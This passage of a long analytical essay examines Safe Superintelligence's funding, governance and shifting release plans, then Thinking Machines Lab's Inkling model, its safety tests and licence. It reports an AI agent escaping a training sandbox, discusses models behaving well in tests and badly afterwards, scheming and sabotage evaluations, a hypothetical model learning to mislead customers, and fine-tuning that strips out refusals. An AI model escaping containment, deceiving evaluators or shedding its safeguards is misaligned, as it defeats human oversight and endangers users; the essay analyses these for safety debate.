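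Sutskever also declined to say that other labs were too careless to be trusted. He told Reuters that he had "a very high opinion about the industry" and expected the other companies to realise what they were facing, perhaps at different times. Of SSI, he claimed only that "we think we can make a contribution". He may have been tactful, but if he meant it, the case for a new company depends less on its rivals' failings than on his research idea, which he later said under oath was also his reason for leaving OpenAI. The safety argument appears in SSI's written statement, while Sutskever emphasised the scientific one more in interviews.

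#### A system that nobody outside has tried

Millions of people use public chatbots, and those who try hard to make them misbehave find faults that the developers missed. A lab that strictly follows the straight shot loses this testing, so the first system it releases is also the most dangerous one it has ever built. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, ran small experimental reactors before large power stations and changed their practice after accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

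SSI's defenders can reply that a lab can test a system without releasing it, by attacking its own models or letting a few outside specialists examine them in private. They can add that releasing a system is a dangerous way to find out whether it will cause a catastrophe. This is a good argument against releasing an untested superintelligence, but a much weaker one for holding back less capable systems, whose failures people could survive and learn from. Private testing by specialists would answer part of the objection, but the founders did not mention any. Sutskever has since said that even a straight shot could involve gradual release.

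### Investors with nothing to sell

OpenAI also began outside the market, but its computing bills led it to take on investors. When SSI launched, the blogger Willison (2024) quoted the financial columnist Matt Levine's joke that OpenAI periodically "shoots out a new AI firm" to build AGI safely, without OpenAI's commercial pressures.

SSI needed investors from the start. In September 2024, when it had ten employees, it raised $1 billion. Business Day's sources put its valuation at $5 billion. The investors were the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel, and NFDG, a partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. Gross, SSI's chief executive, was therefore also one of its backers. The money was all cash, with no cloud computing credits, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). This left SSI free to choose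 its cloud supplier.

By April 2025, SSI had raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation*. The investment firm Greenoaks led the round and reportedly put in $500 million. SSI's valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months, though the company still had no revenue and had shown the public nothing.

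Gross said the company wanted investors who "understand, respect and support our mission", and they may well be patient, but they still expect to make money. An investor who bought in at $32 billion and hopes for a tenfold return needs SSI to be worth $320 billion, or more if it issues new shares that dilute the old ones. Investors can get that return only if SSI builds superintelligence and sells it, if larger companies or the stock market buy the shares, or if new investors pay more for them in a later round. Relying on later rounds creates a deadline, because a lab that depends on investment has to persuade someone of its progress before the money runs out. The founders promised insulation only from "short-term" pressure, and that limited promise is believable.

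Alphabet and Nvidia, which also had other business with AI labs, both joined the 2025 round, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Alphabet owns Google, which develops rival models, and that same week its cloud division announced a deal to sell SSI access to Google's AI chips. The legal scholar Gad Weiss argues that large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups for strategic reasons, such as early access to technology and talent. He adds in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that whoever controls a start-up's computing power can influence it without holding any votes. A lab that depends on a competitor's chips is not fully insulated from such influence, though there is no public sign that Alphabet has used its position in this way.

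#### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025 and also tried to hire Sutskever. He refused both offers, according to CNBC's sources, cited in *Meta tried to buy Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO* (Hemmadi, 2025). Meta then opened talks to hire Gross and Friedman and buy out their fund. Gross left SSI on 29 June and joined Meta's new AI lab.

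Sutskever told staff and investors on 3 July that he had become chief executive and Levy had become president, in a message posted in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025). He wrote that SSI was flattered by the interest from possible buyers but was "focused on seeing our work through", and added, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." A year later SSI took money from Nvidia to increase its compute, or computing power, tenfold, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

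Sutskever's refusal to sell the company to Meta is the best evidence so far that he meant what he wrote in 2024, though nobody outside the company knows what price he turned down. Gross's exit is evidence to the contrary. The founders had described their team and investors as "all aligned to achieve SSI", but within about a year Gross, who was in charge of fundraising and computing power, had left to work for Meta.

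### What holds SSI to its mission

The founders did not say who sits on SSI's board, who could overrule Sutskever, what result would make them stop, or who outside the company would check their work. A recruiting page does not have to cover all this, but SSI did not cover it elsewhere on its site either. By December 2025 its updates page had two entries, one on the first funding round and one on Gross's departure.

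OpenAI has since outlined the kind of stopping rule that SSI lacks. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. So far this is only a proposal, and OpenAI may never follow it. But it sets a condition for going further, whereas SSI's promise that "safety always remains ahead" leaves that judgement entirely to SSI.

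The founders also did not say who would control a superintelligence once they had built it. In the 2023 interview, Sutskever listed alignment as the first of three challenges. The second was that people have their own interests, and "who knows what's going to happen" if they control superintelligences. The third was that a good arrangement might not last, because ideas and organisations keep evolving. The founding statement treats safety as a technical problem, which covers only the first challenge.

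SSI's legal form does little to make up for this. Business Day reported that the company has a "regular for-profit structure", unlike OpenAI. Anthropic, by contrast, is a public benefit corporation, as its advisers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), such a company is still for profit, but its directors can put public goals ahead of sales and profits. Anthropic has also given considerable power to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

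OpenAI's nonprofit origins also gave public officials a say in its 2025 reorganisation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated over the terms. Delaware's attorney general said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025). SSI was never a charity, so those officials have no similar opportunity to influence it.

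Weiss doubts that special legal forms achieve much. Directors of an ordinary American corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Outside guardians often lack the knowledge or leverage to use their formal powers. The OpenAI crisis supports Weiss on this point, since the directors had the legal right to fire Altman but still had to take him back.

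If Weiss is right, SSI's ordinary corporate form allows Sutskever to put safety first but does not require it, and anyone who replaced him would have the same freedom. Weiss notes that an ordinary corporation can write veto rights into its charter or its agreements with shareholders. SSI could, for example, give an independent body a veto over the release of a model or the sale of the company. American corporations file their charters with a state, so outsiders could check SSI's for such a clause, but agreements with shareholders are usually private.

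## How Safe Superintelligence's plan changed

Nothing SSI has published prevents Sutskever from changing its plan, and within a year and a half he said publicly that he might. The fullest account of his thinking is *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on 25 November 2025. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot at superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe."

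Sutskever appears to have given this interview in November 2025, so he was reconsidering the plan eight months before SSI's deal with the chipmaker Nvidia. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), an essay posted the day the interview was released, calls it his second with Patel and gives SSI's funding as $3 billion, the total before Nvidia's new investment. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) dates the interview to July 2026, the month of the deal, but that looks like a mistake, and there is no sign of another interview.

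### Why he thinks today's models fall short

Sutskever started by asking why models do very well on hard tests but have a much smaller economic effect than you would expect from their scores. For example, when a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, the fix can introduce a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the next fix can bring back the first.

His explanation involves two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and developers hardly need to choose the data because they use nearly everything. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and is trained on its scores, so developers have to choose the tasks. He suspects that they pick ones resembling the public tests. This would matter less if models could apply what they learn more widely, but he thinks they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to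 a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. He and Patel agreed that a student who does very well after 100 hours would have a better career.

Evolution might explain why people learn from less data than AI models do. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and computer code from little data, and our ancestors needed neither, so he infers that humans have a better general method of learning.

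Sutskever gives a supporting role to value functions, which are learned estimates of how well things are going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and that one grade is then used to train every step. A value function provides feedback sooner. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a model that abandons a line of proof after a thousand steps could immediately learn not to try it again. Sutskever thinks emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage, then took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

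*Highlights* objects that the damage may have harmed the man's reasoning as well as his emotions, and that emotions are far more complex than Sutskever assumes. This weakens the biological argument more than the engineering one, since a chess program can use a value function without having emotions. Sutskever says that anything a value function can do is possible without one, "just more slowly". He thinks better generalization is what's missing. He has ideas about how to achieve it but would not discuss them.

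He also suggested that alignment is difficult for the same reason. A model's abilities to learn and to pursue human values are both fragile, and he asked whether these are "instances of unreliable generalization". If they are, one discovery could make AI both more capable and safer, which would make SSI's 2024 promise to work on the two in tandem somewhat more concrete. But a system that generalizes well will pursue a bad goal in new situations as reliably as a good one. If its training rewarded it for pleasing testers, it might become extremely reliable at that. SSI would still have to give it the right goal, and Sutskever didn't explain how.

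Other researchers doubt that anything fundamental is missing. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Sutskever had said in the interview that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that they would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. Frontier models have improved quickly since then, which fits poorly with his original remark but is compatible with the clarification, though the clarification is much harder to test.

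Sutskever forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* criticizes him for saying that nobody knows how to build such systems and then talking as if they were certain to arrive.

### A superintelligence that learns on the job

Sutskever now describes the intended product as something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a brilliant student who doesn't know very much yet. Its owners would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. He said people also lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning, adding new skills throughout life.

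On this view, release is a period of trial and error, which could reduce risk because the system would make its early mistakes while it still knew little. Patel doubted that the period would last, because copies of the system could learn every job at once and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. He thought the result would be superintelligent in practice even if it never improved its own code. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible, but thought the size of the world and different national rules might slow it.

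He also expected competing companies to specialise, so that no single company would take everything. Patel replied that the first company with such a learner could have it learn every job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that it would not happen. He gave little support for that view, though the question matters a great deal if SSI succeeds.

#### Would the safety tests still apply?

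Developers currently test a model and then freeze its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so the tests still describe the model people use after release. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up stored notes, according to Transformer, and its weights have not changed. Once a model keeps changing its own weights, the tests done before release describe an earlier version. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in 2026 that "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

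New learning can overwrite a model's old learning, including its safety training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Users can also teach the model bad habits, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a company uses one copy in sales. Nobody has attacked it and it passed every honesty test before release, but it learns that slightly misleading customers closes deals. If the copies pool their learning, the one advising hospital patients may pick up the same habit, and the fault would be difficult to trace. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that models with several learning systems running in parallel can be "really hard to control" because nobody knows which one is making the mistakes.

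Developers could limit the drift by freezing the model at intervals, testing it again and restoring an older version if it failed, though monthly tests would leave up to a month of behaviour untested. They could also let only a small part of the model change. Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, trains a few added weights on top of a frozen model, and Google's Titans design updates a small memory module while the core stays fixed. Either method preserves most of what the developers tested, but Transformer notes that low-rank adaptation can't handle large changes in skill, and Sutskever wants a system that can learn whole professions. A small addition could also change how the whole model behaves.

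A developer could also test the learning process by giving the model corrupt teachers and checking whether its values change. This safeguard is the closest to Sutskever's hope for better generalization, because it tests whether the model can keep its values in a new setting, as a person with firm values does in a new job. SSI has not said publicly which of these safeguards, if any, it would use.

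### Letting the world see it coming

Sutskever said he had changed his mind over the previous year and now placed "more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". He argued that even most people who work on AI can't imagine systems far more powerful than the ones they use, so essays about future AI have little effect compared with seeing it. He predicted that once AI started to feel powerful, fierce competitors would cooperate on safety, companies would become "much more paranoid", and governments and the public would want to do something.

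Patel objected that developers learn from failures in public use, and gave aeroplanes and Linux as examples. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. But that question is most of the disagreement, because if the first system released is already superintelligent, gradual release only limits how many people it reaches at the start.

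Some of what he predicted has begun to happen. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox. The pause supports the idea that powerful AI makes companies more cautious, but SSI had shown nothing by then, so it is unclear how much an SSI release would add to that caution. It would add most if SSI's system were different enough to pose dangers people had not already seen.

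Sutskever acknowledged that a successful release would also show rivals "that something different is possible, and that is information", even if they could not see how it worked. A demonstration that alarms governments may therefore also speed up the race between AI labs.

### Care for sentient life

Sutskever proposed that companies aim for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning all beings that can feel. He thought things could go well for quite some time if the first several extremely powerful systems had this concern. He argued that such concern may be easier to achieve than concern for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. People model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, and he thought this gives rise to empathy, including empathy for animals.

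Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, numbering in the trillions and later the quadrillions. If there were eight trillion AIs, humans would make up about 0.1% of sentient beings at today's population. An AI that gave every being equal weight could hand most of the world's land and energy to other AIs, without malice or any failure in its training. Sutskever conceded, "It's possible it's not the best criterion." He still wanted the idea to be considered, and thought companies should have a short list of such ideas ready. Giving humans extra weight would answer Patel's objection, but the goal would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

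Sutskever's main reason for thinking that this kind of care would be easy to build depends on his assumption that AI will be sentient. If that assumption is true, however, humans could be hugely outnumbered. Human empathy for animals also offers little reassurance, since people still farm them for food. Sutskever admitted that one might say this empathy is "not big enough".

Others don't expect care to emerge at all. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that, without techniques nobody has invented yet, a superintelligence would be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also thinks such a system would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Sutskever's remarks about evolution give these views some support. He finds it mysterious that genes could make people care about something as abstract as their social standing. He considered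 whether evolution assigns such desires to fixed places in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. Human beings show that a mind can have such concerns built in, but engineers can't yet learn from them how to do it.

Sutskever also said that "we might not like the results" if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible aim like this one. He suggested that the answer might be to avoid building an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, since people tire of one reward and move on to another.

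### A cap on the most powerful systems

Sutskever also thought it would help if the power of the strongest superintelligence "was somehow capped". A cap would limit the damage from a system with bad goals even if alignment had not been solved. He was particularly worried about AI running on continent-sized computer clusters. He said some kind of agreement would be good, but he did not know how to impose a limit. He also suggested that superintelligent systems could be narrow, each useful in its own field.

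OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, published in November 2026, is more specific. Constantin reports that it would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Perplexity is also a poor measure for Sutskever's learner. A system that knew little at release could be well within the limit, then exceed it by learning on the job. A cap on computing power might work better, because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can predict what a system will learn.

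None of this resolves Sutskever's older worry that good arrangements do not last. He considered giving every person an AI to earn money and argue politics for them, but thought people would end up approving its reports without taking part. The only stable solution he could offer was for people to become part AI through brain implants, and he said he didn't like it.

### Reversal or refinement?

The main differences between the founding statement and the interview are these:

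| Point | June 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | A safe superintelligence | Undecided, with more weight on showing AI early |
| Meaning of superintelligence | Not defined | A system that can learn any job |
| Source of safety | Safety research stays ahead of capabilities | Better generalization, care for sentient life, perhaps a cap on power |
| The market | A distraction | Still a "rat race", but staying out has a cost |
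| The public | No role described | People respond once they see powerful AI |
| Other labs | Not mentioned | They will come to share the same alignment strategy |

The technical goal became more detailed without contradicting the original, but the change on secrecy was closer to a reversal. In 2024 the founders presented isolation from the market as a protection. By 2025 Sutskever still valued it, but he also believed that keeping powerful AI out of sight deprives the world of a warning. He also gave a practical reason for changing course, that superintelligence might take a long time.

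Sutskever said only that his change of mind "may back-propagate into the plans of our company". The official description of SSI has not changed, and a July 2026 announcement still calls it a "straight-shot" lab (NVIDIA, 2026). Releasing an early model would break SSI's 2024 promise but follow its founder's later reasoning, so outsiders can no longer take continued silence as clear evidence of good faith.

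The interview also weakened the case for SSI's existence. Patel asked twice what SSI would do differently to make superintelligence go well. Sutskever said that it had a different technical approach and described the company as "an attempt to be a voice and a participant". He expects that as AI grows stronger, every lab will settle on much the same alignment strategy. If he is right, SSI's safety advantage over its rivals will shrink, and it will matter less which lab reaches superintelligence first. The remaining case for SSI is that it might discover something about generalization that the other labs need and lack.

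### Nvidia's investment

In the interview, Sutskever said SSI had enough computing power to test its ideas. He said that he and his colleagues had built AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, with two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He also said larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI split its computing power among many more projects.

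On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership that would give SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems and raise its computing power tenfold. Nvidia, already a shareholder, also made a "substantial investment" but did not disclose the amount. Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," which could mean that small experiments had proved his ideas or that the results were promising but inconclusive.

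Nvidia invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research, so at least one outsider has looked at it. But Nvidia had a commercial reason to judge it favorably. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia credited SSI with significant research milestones, but the companies' announcement names none and mentions no safety test.

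SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The Nvidia deal makes SSI less dependent on Google, which builds rival models. It also commits SSI to helping Nvidia develop its computing platforms by sharing "unique insights into the future of AI". Nvidia sells chips to other AI developers too, so some of what SSI has learned in secret could help its competitors by improving the hardware they buy.

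### The August rumour and what followed

A few days after the Nvidia announcement, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would launch its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just received access to the year's most important new model, which he did not name. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how other posts then connected the two remarks, including an admittedly unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

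The next day, Globes reported speculation that SSI's model could update its weights while reading a document, and that SSI had solved the loss of information and safety restraint that spoiled earlier attempts. If true, this would address part of the worry about drift. But the newspaper named no expert who had tested the model, and it conceded that SSI had not necessarily made a safer model. It also wrote, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, which is the kind of pressure the founders had promised to keep away from their work.

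SSI had launched nothing by the end of August, and by mid-November 2026 it had still published nothing. By then FutureSearch had cut its estimate of the chance of a release or announcement before 2027 from 38% to 8%. It thinks the most likely outcome is that SSI shows nothing before the end of 2028 (42%), and the second most likely is a research publication or demonstration (30%). A research paper would let outsiders start to judge Sutskever's claims about generalization without SSI releasing the model.

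## Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, who supplied much of the evidence against Sam Altman in 2023 and then worked to bring him back, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her company's approach is almost the opposite of Safe Superintelligence's. It sells a service, publishes research and gives away models, so outsiders can compare much of what it promised with what it has done.

### The founding page

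On its founding page, Thinking Machines Lab named three gaps that remained despite rapid progress in AI: scientists' understanding of the strongest systems lagged behind their capabilities, a few top labs held most of the knowledge of how to train them, and people found them hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The company therefore aimed to make AI "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It wanted to build systems that work with people, not only fully autonomous ones, and models "at the frontier of capabilities" in fields like science and programming.

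Murati and her cofounders wrote that concentrated knowledge of frontier models limits public discussion of AI and people's ability to use it effectively. They did not make the related safety argument that if hardly anyone outside the large labs understands these models, hardly anyone can tell when a lab is being careless, and that spreading the knowledge might therefore lower the risk.

Safety has a passage of its own further down, in a part of the page about learning from products. The company calls its approach "empirical and iterative" and makes three promises:

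1. To keep "a high safety bar", which means preventing misuse of its released models "while maximizing users' freedom".
2. To share best practices and recipes for building safe AI with the rest of the industry.
3. To speed up outside research on alignment by sharing code, datasets and model specs, which are written descriptions of how a developer wants its model to behave.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 18 February 2025 that Thinking Machines Lab planned to publish code and safety work, so the company didn't add these plans later to match what it had done.

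Almost any AI company could promise a high safety bar. The company's promises to share things are more useful because outsiders can check whether it has kept them. The company also believes its work will help because methods developed for present systems, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and monitoring after release, will yield lessons for more capable ones. Like the early release of weaker systems, this approach works only while failures are survivable. The argument is also less convincing for a system capable enough to behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

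### The founders' backgrounds

Some of the founders knew far more about alignment than the short safety passage suggests. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* lists five co-founders besides Murati, all of whom had worked at OpenAI: John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Weng had been a vice-president of research focused on safety. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped design ChatGPT, became the scientific lead of its alignment work after Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. That August he moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment.

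Schulman left Anthropic, the lab with the most developed safety case, after about six months to join Thinking Machines, whose safety case was one paragraph long. His record is good evidence that Thinking Machines had people who could do serious alignment work, but it does not show that the company was founded for that purpose.

At least three of the five co-founders have since left. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* reports that Mark Zuckerberg offered to buy the company and, when Murati declined, tried to hire her staff. Tulloch turned down a six-year contract worth up to $1.5 billion but joined Meta in October 2025. Zoph and Metz went back to OpenAI in January 2026. None of the three had safety as his main job, so their departures are stronger evidence of how much companies will pay for researchers than of a dispute over risk. Soumith Chintala, who co-created the widely used AI software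 PyTorch, joined the lab from Meta in November 2025.

### Research, code and Tinker

The company has kept its general promise to publish. It opened a research blog in September 2025 with a post on why a model can give different answers to the same question even on settings meant to make its output repeatable. The company released its first product, Tinker, in October.

Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on your own examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its contracts. This normally takes expensive chips and specialised engineers. With Tinker, customers supply the data, the scoring rule and the training procedure, and Thinking Machines runs the job on its own machines. The company also publishes example code. A newsletter, *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, describes a paper the company wrote with the investment firm Bridgewater in June 2026,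 in which a fine-tuned open model outperformed the leading closed models at a tenth of the price, a result close to the aim stated on the company's founding page.

By June 2026 the company had also shown "interaction models", its main attempt at AI that works with people. An ordinary chatbot waits for the user to finish before it replies. The new system takes in sound and video in 200-millisecond slices, and a fast model keeps up the conversation while a slower one works on harder problems in the background. Particle.news' *Thinking Machines Introduces Interaction Models for Real-Time, Multimodal AI* reports a response time of about 0.4 seconds, based on the company's own tests. People who can interrupt an AI mid-task may catch its mistakes sooner, which would help with safety, but the company promotes the system as a way to make collaboration more natural.

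### Inkling

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, the first general model it had trained from scratch. Inkling accepts text, images and audio and responds in text. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens (fragments of text, images, audio and video).

Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them, about 4%, for any one token. Each of the model's expert layers contains 256 small networks, or "experts". For each token, a router picks six of them, which work alongside two that are always on. The model therefore takes much less computation to run than its size suggests, but all of its parameters still have to be held in memory. The full version needs about two terabytes of graphics memory, or sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, while a compressed version runs on four newer chips. Anyone can download Inkling, but few individuals own a machine that can run it, so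 most people who want to use it will rent one or go through a hosting company.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote in its release announcement, *Inkling*, that the model "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". In the company's own results, Inkling scored 29.7% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 scored 40.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%. Inkling fell short of the frontier models the company had promised on its founding page.

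The company offered Inkling as a base for other people's models. To demonstrate this, its staff asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to avoid the letter "e". The model wrote the training job, ran it on Tinker and checked the result in about 27 minutes. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines also used other open models to build Inkling, and that the last phase of training used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

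Giving away its Inkling model helps Thinking Machines find customers. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), pointed out that its rivals charge for access to a model, while Thinking Machines charges for Tinker. The company can earn more as more people want to use Tinker to customise Inkling.

### How the company tested it

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers three kinds of danger. The testers checked everyday conversations for flattery, manipulation, emotional dependence and going along with users' delusions. For weapons and hacking, they measured the model's knowledge and whether it could guide someone through a dangerous procedure. For loss of control, they assessed its ability to act on its own, deceive strategically and sabotage work, and found it "materially below frontier capabilities".

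The published scores come from two tests of refusals. StrongREJECT consists of plainly harmful requests, and Inkling scored 98.6%. Nearly every other model scored within about a point of that, so the test barely distinguishes between them. FORTRESS is more informative because it pairs harmful requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that look similar. A model that refuses everything does well on the harmful requests but badly on the harmless ones.

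| Model | Weights | Harmful requests (higher is safer) | Harmless look-alikes (higher is more helpful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
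| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |

The company wrote that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open model it compared, with a lead of 0.4 points over Nvidia's Nemotron on harmful requests. Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), for a lighter version of the model, added MiniMax M2.7 to the comparison. MiniMax M2.7 beat Inkling by more than 8 points on harmful requests, though it also refused more harmless ones. Inkling does well on this test for an open model, but it is not clearly the best.

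Refusals matter less for an open model, since anyone with the weights can train them away. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested for this. Its staff fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then measured how much those versions could help with weapons and hacking. The fine-tuned versions gave no help beyond what existing open models already provide.

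Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage, and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found that Inkling did not meaningfully increase real-world risk over existing open models or, where they were assessing safeguards, that its safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. The company gives no scores from these tests, so readers have to rely on its summary.

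#### No worse than what is already out there

These results led to the conclusion that Inkling posed no "risk of material uplift beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". This is a sensible test for a company that is behind, because people would still have had access to GLM 5.2 if Inkling had been withheld.

This is still a weaker standard than Thinking Machines seemed to promise on its founding page, because it sets no fixed limit. Suppose each new open model scores 5% higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, and each developer judges the difference too small to matter. After ten releases the score is 63% higher, even though every developer passed its own test. Thinking Machines partly accepts this point. It calls the comparison with other models "important but not sufficient", says it also considered whether Inkling made existing dangers easier to reach,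 and expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

Meta applied much the same test in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) to a coding model with 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of Inkling's total. Meta published its risk assessment as a separate report, while Thinking Machines gave Inkling's a few paragraphs in the model card. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, liked the release but found the card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" and the accompanying document on training data even shorter, "with almost nothing of interest in it".

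Thinking Machines Lab has fallen furthest short of its founding promises on model specs. In 2025 it said it would share them to help outside alignment research. In 2026 it trained Inkling to follow what it called an "internal spec" of safe behaviour, and Scale AI checked the model against it. A researcher who sees Inkling behave strangely needs the spec to tell whether the training failed or the company intended the behaviour.

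### What a licence can stop

Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permanently lets anyone use, alter and pass on the weights for any purpose, as long as they keep the legal notices. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids people to use the model to help build mass-casualty weapons, attack power grids or other critical infrastructure, write malicious code, sexualise children, track people without authorisation, run scams or impersonate real individuals. It also bans some uses that are often legal, such as automated decisions that affect someone's rights in employment, housing or insurance.

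The Apache 2.0 licence and the use policy don't fit together well. Copying a protected work without permission is unlawful, so anyone who breaks a copyright licence's conditions can lose the right to copy the work. But Apache 2.0 contains no condition about weapons or scams, so the use policy has to work as a contract, which binds only those who agree to it. Thinking Machines says people agree by downloading the weights. American courts have often declined to enforce terms on people who had no clear notice of them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, since no person chose the numbers.

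In *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror* on Hugging Face, xlr8harder offers a copy of the weights under Apache 2.0 and states that the use policy is not a condition of using it. xlr8harder adds that this does not affect any agreement a person may have made directly with Thinking Machines. Someone who downloads only the copy has made no such agreement and can therefore avoid the policy.

Even a contract without loopholes would be hard to enforce, because the company can't see what people do with Inkling on their own machines. Someone planning a chemical attack will not be deterred by the terms either. The policy will mostly influence businesses that have lawyers and a reputation to lose, which is still useful. The company can enforce it on Tinker, where it holds the weights and can cut a customer off.

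The policy may also hinder safety research by telling users not to "circumvent, disable, or remove" protective measures in the model. This rule is badly worded and may apply only to people who do this in order to break the other rules. Read broadly, it would forbid outsiders from repeating the company's own best safety test, in which staff trained the model to stop refusing requests.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

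Thinking Machines makes a respectable case that open weights help safety research. Researchers need access to a model's internals to see how its safeguards work, and much of what they know about the weakness of refusals comes from open models. They learned to search automatically for strings of text that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They also found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Fine-tuning also lets them find out the worst a model can do. Closed developers can do this work on their own models, but outsiders then have to trust the results.

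Open models can also help defenders. The team that won a US government AI cybersecurity contest fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. The company also argues that without strong open models, a few labs will hold all the expertise and leave everyone else "less able to understand, adapt, or govern the technology".

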